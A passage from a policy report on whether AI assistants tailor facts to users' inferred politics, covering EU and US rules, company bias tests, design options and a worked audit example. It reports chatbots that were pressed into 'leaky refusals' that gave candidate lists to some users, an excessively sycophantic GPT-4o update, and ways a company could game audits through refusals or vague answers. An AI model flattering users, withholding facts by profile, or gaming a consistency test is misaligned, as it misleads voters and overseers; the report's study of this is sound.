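Both articles fit the part of ChatGPT that chooses web pages. If memory changes which news sites it cites about a tariff, that closely resembles a personalized search ranking. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue similarly when discussing OpenAI's duty to assess risks, writing that the Act's concern with algorithmic amplification "maps directly onto how ChatGPT selects, ranks, and cites sources."

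These rules are harder to apply to a paragraph ChatGPT writes. An assistant that puts the 12% price rise last for one user is deciding the prominence of information, which arguably fits the definition. But legislators were thinking of systems that rank existing posts and products, not ones that write new sentences. The explanation Article 27 requires would also reveal little. A social network can name signals such as likes and follows, while OpenAI might truthfully write "your question and relevant context" without helping anyone understand why they didn't see the price of washing machines.

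An option without profiling would be more useful, but the definition of profiling doesn't clearly cover every case. Such an option would presumably exclude a guess that the user is a Republican. It is less clear whether it would exclude custom instructions the user wrote, or a guess the model makes from the wording of the question. No court has considered how Article 38 applies to ChatGPT, since OpenAI doesn't have to comply yet.

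### The Filter Bubble Transparency Act

An American bill, the Filter Bubble Transparency Act, answers some of these questions better. Senator John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, first introduced it in 2019 (Office of Sen. John Thune, 2024). A Senate committee unanimously approved it in August 2026 as part of the Kids Online Safety Act (Office of Sen. John Thune, 2026). The bill isn't law, and the House has passed its own children's safety bill (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

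The version introduced in the U.S. Senate (2025) distinguishes between data that people expressly provide to choose what they see and all other data. Search terms, saved preferences and followed accounts count as expressly provided, and the bill also allows a user's current approximate location. Browsing history doesn't count, and neither do inferences about the user, even those based on data the user provided.

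A platform that uses anything else would have to notify users and let them easily switch to a version that doesn't. It couldn't charge them more for switching or refuse to serve them. Its terms and conditions would have to list the kinds of data the algorithm uses and what it is designed to maximize, such as time spent on the platform. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce these rules.

This distinction would work fairly well for an assistant. The unpersonalized version could use the question, the user's approximate location and any custom instruction asking for a conservative viewpoint. It couldn't use a guess about the user's politics based on a question about a hunting license. It also couldn't use a remark about party loyalty from September, because the user didn't make it to choose which facts to see about a tariff in December.

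But the 2025 bill covers services that mainly host content from their users, so it would leave out ChatGPT. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* shows that the committee advanced separate bills on chatbots at the same session. The notice in Thune's bill is also weaker than the notices the Federal Trade Commission's accuracy proposal could require, because a platform may show it once and let the user dismiss it.

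Thune's bill also leaves personalization on unless the user turns it off. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Algorithmic Choice and Transparency Act* (2025) would make the unpersonalized version the default for the users it covers. Because people rarely change settings, this default could matter more than any notice.

### Published audit results

The most demanding option would require a company to regularly compare answers across political profiles and publish how often the facts changed, broken down by topic and type of personal information. This wouldn't depend on users noticing anything. Journalists might learn that inferred politics changed which facts people got in 2% of answers about tariffs, but that location almost never did. The company would need realistic test profiles and a way to repeat the tests whenever it changed the model or the memory system.

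In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue that companies offering AI products should evaluate them and responsibly disclose information about personalization. They cite predictive policing, where public outcry over audits led to systems being suspended or substantially modified. But they warn that transparency doesn't guarantee accountability and can do harm if it exposes sensitive information.

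People could not use published averages to judge the answers they personally received. Unless a regulator chose the measure, the company with the loosest definition of a missing fact might report the best results, much as Qwen3-8B did when it checked its own claims.

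## Which answers could be required to be the same for everyone?

A consistency rule suits questions whose answers can be looked up much better than questions of judgment. A workable rule would require assistants to give everyone in a precinct the same polling place, but let users choose how assistants discuss whether a tariff was worth its cost.

### Five kinds of question

| Kind of question | Example | Who could supply the standard | What could still vary |
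|---|---|---|---|
| Voting dates and eligibility | What is the deadline to register? | State and local election officials | Location, language, reading level and the voter's circumstances |
| Official statistics | What was the unemployment rate last month? | The agency that publishes the figure | Level of detail, and regional figures for people who want them |
| Settled science | Do vaccines contain microchips? | Scientific academies and reviews of the evidence | Simplicity and examples |
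| Contested empirical questions | Did the tariff create factory jobs? | Nobody, but a company could match its own answers | Depth, and a viewpoint the user asks for |
| Value judgments | Was the tariff worth it? | Nobody | Almost everything |

Voting questions are the best candidates because officials have already settled the answers. ISD, a research group that tested six models on election questions, points out that voting rules can change from one election to the next. The rules also vary by place, so the correct answer depends on where the user lives and perhaps on whether they have moved recently. It rarely depends on their party, except in states where only registered members can vote in a party's primary.

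Official statistics are almost as well suited to a uniform answer, although agencies revise them and many Americans distrust them. A rule could require assistants to report the figure the agency published, with the date. Someone who thinks the government fakes its unemployment figures can still accept that it published a particular figure.

Someone has to decide which scientific claims are settled. If governments had drawn up a list of approved facts in 1970, it would probably have included the false belief that stress causes most stomach ulcers. A safer rule would require each company to give all its users the same account and let it correct that account as the evidence changes.

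On contested questions, a regulator can check whether Democrats and Republicans hear about the same main findings, even though it can't say which answer is right. If economists disagree about how many factory jobs a tariff created, both groups should get the high and low estimates. For value judgments, a rule could reasonably require only that any figures the assistant mentions be consistent with those it gives other people.

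Many real questions mix these categories. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document about how the company wants its models to behave, sorts questions in a similar way, and one of its examples suggests a test. A user asks who is on "the roster of the giants," and the model remembers that the user is a San Francisco Giants fan, so it lists that team's players. Memory helped the model work out which question the user was asking, but it didn't change who was on the team. By the same test, an assistant could use a remembered address to find the right registration deadline, but it couldn't use the memory that a user has a hunting license to decide whether to mention the price of washing machines.

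### What companies already promise

OpenAI comes closest to promising consistency. In the October 2025 Model Spec, it wrote that the factual parts of an answer to an objective question "should not differ based on how the user's question is phrased." That sentence covers how users word their questions, but not what the assistant remembers about them. The Model Spec also bars models from misleading people by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding. The word "deliberately" causes the same difficulty here as in the FCC's news-distortion policy.

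OpenAI also wrote that explicit instructions can override its honesty rule but implicit ones can't. A consistency rule could likewise allow viewpoints users ask for but not ones the assistant guesses they want.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tested how well the company's models stay objective when questions use loaded wording. For each of 100 topics, OpenAI wrote five versions of a question, ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. An AI grader then scored the answers for five kinds of bias, including one-sided coverage. OpenAI's standard was that objectivity "should be invariant to prompt slant," although a model could match the user's tone.

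The models came close to this standard on neutral and mildly slanted questions but showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. Charged liberal questions increased bias the most. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias, but the figure is that low partly because most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. The test left out web search, which can affect which facts a user gets.

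Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe OpenAI's test of how well its models follow the Model Spec as a whole. Across 596 prompts, compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. They warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since the prompts aren't weighted by importance. The scores also don't show how often the models broke the promise about facts. *SpecEval* (2025) gives a clearer example of a broken promise, an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, which OpenAI's rules prohibited.

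Anthropic's main commitment in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) is to treat political views even-handedly. The principles it lists for Claude include being accurate and comprehensive on any topic, using neutral terms where possible and not volunteering political opinions. To test even-handedness, Anthropic gave six models 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives, such as requests for essays defending each party's healthcare policies. A model scored well if it gave both sides similar depth, effort and evidence.

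| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Claude graded these answers, but that probably didn't distort the results much, since GPT-5 agreed with its even-handedness ratings 92% of the time. Differences in system prompts may matter more. Anthropic ran GPT-5 and Gemini without them but included them for the other four models, and it acknowledges that they can noticeably affect the scores.

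Even-handedness is also different from consistency. An assistant could write equally good essays for both parties and still give their supporters different facts about a tariff. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score in Anthropic's even-handedness test but the lowest raw consistency score of the 25 models that Banyas and colleagues tested with invented users. Grok 4 did well on both tests.

Google's stated aim of neutrality and Elon Musk's description of Grok as "truth-seeking" are too vague to test. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarizes an NPR investigation, notes that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic published policies for the 2026 midterms, but SpaceX, which now runs Grok, did not.

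Assistants fell short of their makers' promises even on voting, where the facts are clearest. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote in *An update on our election safeguards* that people who ask Claude about politics should get "comprehensive, accurate, and balanced responses." Bot Mutiny reports that in October, researchers working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good found that 13.9% of seven chatbots' answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. Errors in 5.9% of answers could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic objected that the researchers did some of the testing through its API, where some safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit said it had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar.

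### Separating the facts from the user

The most direct way to make facts consistent is to choose them before the model knows anything about the user. Suppose someone asks, "How badly have tariffs hurt shoppers?" The software could handle the question in four steps:

1. It removes the user's name, memories and custom instructions, and rewrites the question neutrally as "How have tariffs affected prices?"
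2. A model searches for evidence and lists the main facts in order of importance.
3. A second model receives the list, the original question and the user's preferences for length and reading level, and writes the answer.
4. A checker confirms that the answer still contains the main facts.

The second model needs the original question to correct a false premise, but it doesn't need the user's politics. If the user wants a one-sentence answer, the model uses the first fact on the list, so everyone who wants a short answer gets the same fact.

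Hagar's TRACE experiments showed that memories about a user can change which sources an assistant cites. This is a good reason to finish the search before the assistant has access to those memories, so that they can't affect which pages the search finds.

The University of Maryland has built VIOLETS, a chatbot for voters. The university says the model has no access to participants' identities. The researchers planned a randomized trial with residents of Montgomery County, Maryland, during the November 2026 midterms.

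The third step is the weak point because the second model can still drop or distort a fact, as assistants sometimes did with news reports in the EBU and BBC's test. The checker is supposed to catch these errors, but it will make mistakes too.

An extra model call would roughly double the cost of an answer, from about two cents to four at the prices Banyas and colleagues paid. A company could spend less by saving the list of facts and reusing it for everyone who asks the same question, until the facts change. It could also use this process only for civic questions, since requests such as poems don't need it.

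Fu and colleagues mention a related idea, self-blinding, as a proposed remedy for sycophancy. The model consults an answer produced without the information that might bias it. This answer is like the reference answer in the last section, except that the model, not the user, sees it.

### Training on pairs of users

A company could also train the model itself to ignore irrelevant information about the user. It would write pairs of prompts that ask the same question but describe different people, then reward the model when both answers contain the same facts. It would also have to reward accuracy and completeness, or the model could learn to give everyone the same useless answer.

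The pairs would need to vary users' opinions and the wording of questions, as well as party labels. Given what Fu and colleagues found, a company that trained only on opinions or only on labels could miss the other. OpenAI's five versions of each question would make reasonable training material for differences in wording.

Anthropic already uses a similar technique called character training, which rewards Claude for answers that fit a set of written traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as liberal or conservative. Anthropic calls the process experimental. GPT-5's improved bias scores are also encouraging, but OpenAI doesn't attribute the improvement to any one method, so it is weak evidence about how well training on pairs would work.

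Generating two answers for each of 100,000 training pairs would cost about $4,000 at two cents per answer. The company would also have to pay for grading and training, but the finished model could answer questions without an extra step. But training only makes a behavior more likely, and a later update can undo it.

Using a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every conversation, takes even fewer resources. Anthropic uses Claude's to tell it to follow the company's political principles, and found that this can make a substantial difference but isn't foolproof. Banyas and colleagues suggest combining outside tests with another Anthropic method, persona vectors, which are patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. A company could use these vectors to spot problems in its training data before they affect users.

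### Sending voters to official sources

An assistant can answer voting questions using a database that someone else keeps up to date. OpenAI announced in October that ChatGPT uses data from Democracy Works on registration, deadlines and voting locations across the United States, in multiple languages (*Election information and safeguards in 2026*, 2026). Democracy Works compiles the data with state and local officials and monitors changes during the election period. Keeping the data current takes continuous work, but one database can serve every assistant and user.

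Such integrations were overdue, since the States United Democracy Center had found that AI platforms often failed to send voters to official election websites. The October study found errors in one in ten of ChatGPT's answers, but researchers may have collected some of those answers before OpenAI announced the new system on October 20, so the study may not be a fair test of that system.

Two experiments suggest that people wouldn't mind a chatbot that sticks to a common set of sources. Ash, Galletta and Opocher, in *BallotBot*, randomly assigned California voters to use either an ordinary digital voter guide or a chatbot with access to official voter guide information. The chatbot improved voters' ability to answer in-depth questions about ballot measures. *A nonpartisan source grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in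 California and Texas. Those who used the chatbot rated its information as trustworthy and unbiased, and reported warmer feelings toward the other party's supporters. Neither result shows that two voters got the same facts.

### A worked example of a rule

A rule could cover 200 civic questions, such as registration deadlines and last month's unemployment rate. It could require that the assistant's answers to different users contradict each other at a rate no more than 0.5 percentage points higher than its repeated answers to the same user do.

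An auditor creates 1,000 realistic profiles, 50 in each of 20 counties. The auditor asks every question twice from every profile, which produces 400,000 answers and costs about $8,000 at two cents each. Software then checks 200,000 pairs of repeated answers and 200,000 pairs from different profiles in the same county, so that both people should get the same deadline.

Suppose the results are:

| Pairs compared | Contradictory pairs | Rate |
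|---|---|---|
| Same user, asked twice | 2,400 | 1.2% |
| Two different users | 3,800 | 1.9% |
| Excess | 1,400 | 0.7 points |

The excess is above the 0.5-point tolerance, so the company fails, but it could reasonably question how certain the auditor is. Contradictions are probably spread unevenly, because an assistant that handles one deadline badly will produce many contradictions on that question and few elsewhere. If the auditor wants to draw conclusions about civic questions in general, the margin of error might therefore be 0.25 points, compared with less than 0.1 if contradictions were spread evenly. The true excess could then be between 0.45 and 0.95 points, so the company might be within the limit.

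The rule should therefore specify how certain the auditor must be. Asking four times as many questions would roughly halve the margin of error, putting the excess between about 0.58 and 0.83 points. An excess in that range would clearly break the rule, and the larger audit would still cost only about $32,000 in queries.

The average can also hide serious problems. The same 0.7 points could come from seven questions with an excess of 20 points each and 193 with none. If one of the seven is the registration deadline, some people will lose their chance to vote. A sensible rule would therefore set a separate limit for each question. It would also check voting answers against official records, because an assistant that gave everyone the same wrong deadline would still be within the limit.

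This test would also miss an assistant that tells Democrats that washing machine prices rose but leaves this out for Republicans. An auditor could check for this by comparing how often each party's supporters receive each main fact. If 90% of answers to Democrats and 70% of answers to Republicans mention the price rise, and the profiles are otherwise similar, the company would need to explain the difference.

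### How a company could pass without improving

The easiest way to avoid contradictions is to refuse to answer. If the assistant in the example refused half of all requests at random, only a quarter of the pairs would contain two answers. The excess would fall from 0.7 points to about 0.18, and the company would pass with a much worse product. OpenAI has argued against this kind of caution in its Model Spec, which calls refusing to discuss a polarizing topic "itself a form of agenda."

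Refusals can also differ between users. Bot Mutiny describes how NPR tested five chatbots with three invented New York voters, one liberal, one conservative and one independent. All five at first declined to recommend candidates. After two or three more prompts, including a claim that the user was in a hurry, four gave lists to the liberal and the conservative, but none gave one to the independent. Grok said it wouldn't tell the user whom to vote for and then offered "a simple, quick list." The researchers at Innovating for the Public Good call these "leaky refusals," and an auditor who asked each question only once would have missed them.

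Vague answers are harder to catch than refusals. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, used as a grader, sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed although one sounded helpful and neutral without doing what the user had asked. An auditor should therefore set a minimum answer rate and check that answers contain the main facts. The rule should also limit contradictions between repeated answers. Without that limit, the company in the example could pass by letting the rate of such contradictions rise from 1.2% to 1.5%.

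Reference lists go out of date. Claude gave registration deadlines for one Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones, and a test based on an old list could have marked such an answer as correct. Each entry needs a date, a source and someone responsible for updating it. Companies should also be able to report mistakes in the list, and they shouldn't fail the test because their assistant gave a newer, correct answer.

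Politicians may also try to control the list. The risk is small for polling places, which anyone can check, and much larger for the effects of a tariff. This is a good reason to limit official lists to voting procedures and published statistics, and to check whether a company's answers agree with one another on everything else. Accusations of bias against conservatives already make any election work fraught for the companies, according to Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*.

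Open-weight models are difficult to cover, even though Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that loaded terminology sways them more than it sways closed models. A rule could apply to any company that offers a chatbot to, say, more than a million people, whoever made the model. It couldn't be enforced against someone who runs a model on their own laptop, and a government that tried to inspect laptops for slanted accounts of tariffs would threaten public debate more than the model does.

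### A law, a contract or a promise

A law would cover every large provider, including those that would never volunteer. A narrow law about voting information would be the easiest to write, because officials already publish the answers. In the United States, even that law could face a First Amendment challenge, and a law about contested questions would be much more vulnerable. Legislators would have to let a regulator set the list of questions and the tolerance, since both would need regular updates.

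A government could instead make consistency a condition of its contracts. Banyas and colleagues interpret President Trump's 2025 order on federal AI purchases to mean that factual answers should be the same whoever asks, but this isn't stated in the passages they quote. A contract could state the requirement explicitly, include the 200 questions and let the agency withhold payment if the chatbot fails.

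A company might then use the same improvements in its consumer product, but it wouldn't have to. Large contracts also give politicians influence over AI companies. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic publicized Claude's neutrality as the Trump administration intensified its campaign against "woke AI." A contract that lists deadlines and statistics would leave less room for such pressure than one that requires neutrality.

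The third option is a voluntary promise that an independent auditor checks. It could start soon, because OpenAI and Anthropic have already published tests that others can build on. The main problem is that a company can change its mind. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model* reports that OpenAI deleted a line about AI models being "politically unbiased by default" from a policy proposal. OpenAI said it was streamlining the document and that the Model Spec still emphasized objectivity. But *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as partly "a target" for how OpenAI's models should behave, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) show that the company revised the Spec again in August.

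A useful promise would be more specific, such as "Users in the same county get the same voting information, whatever their politics, and an independent auditor checks this twice a year." The company could agree to publish the audit results and give a year's notice before withdrawing the promise. If it broke the promise while it was still in effect, the Federal Trade Commission could treat that as deception.

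For voting information, governments could start with contracts and audited promises, and consider a law if major providers refused to take part. For contested questions, an American government should probably go no further than audited promises. A company that made such a promise could compete for users who want to know they are getting the same facts as everyone else, although He and colleagues' experiment suggests that many people would choose the chatbot that agrees with them.
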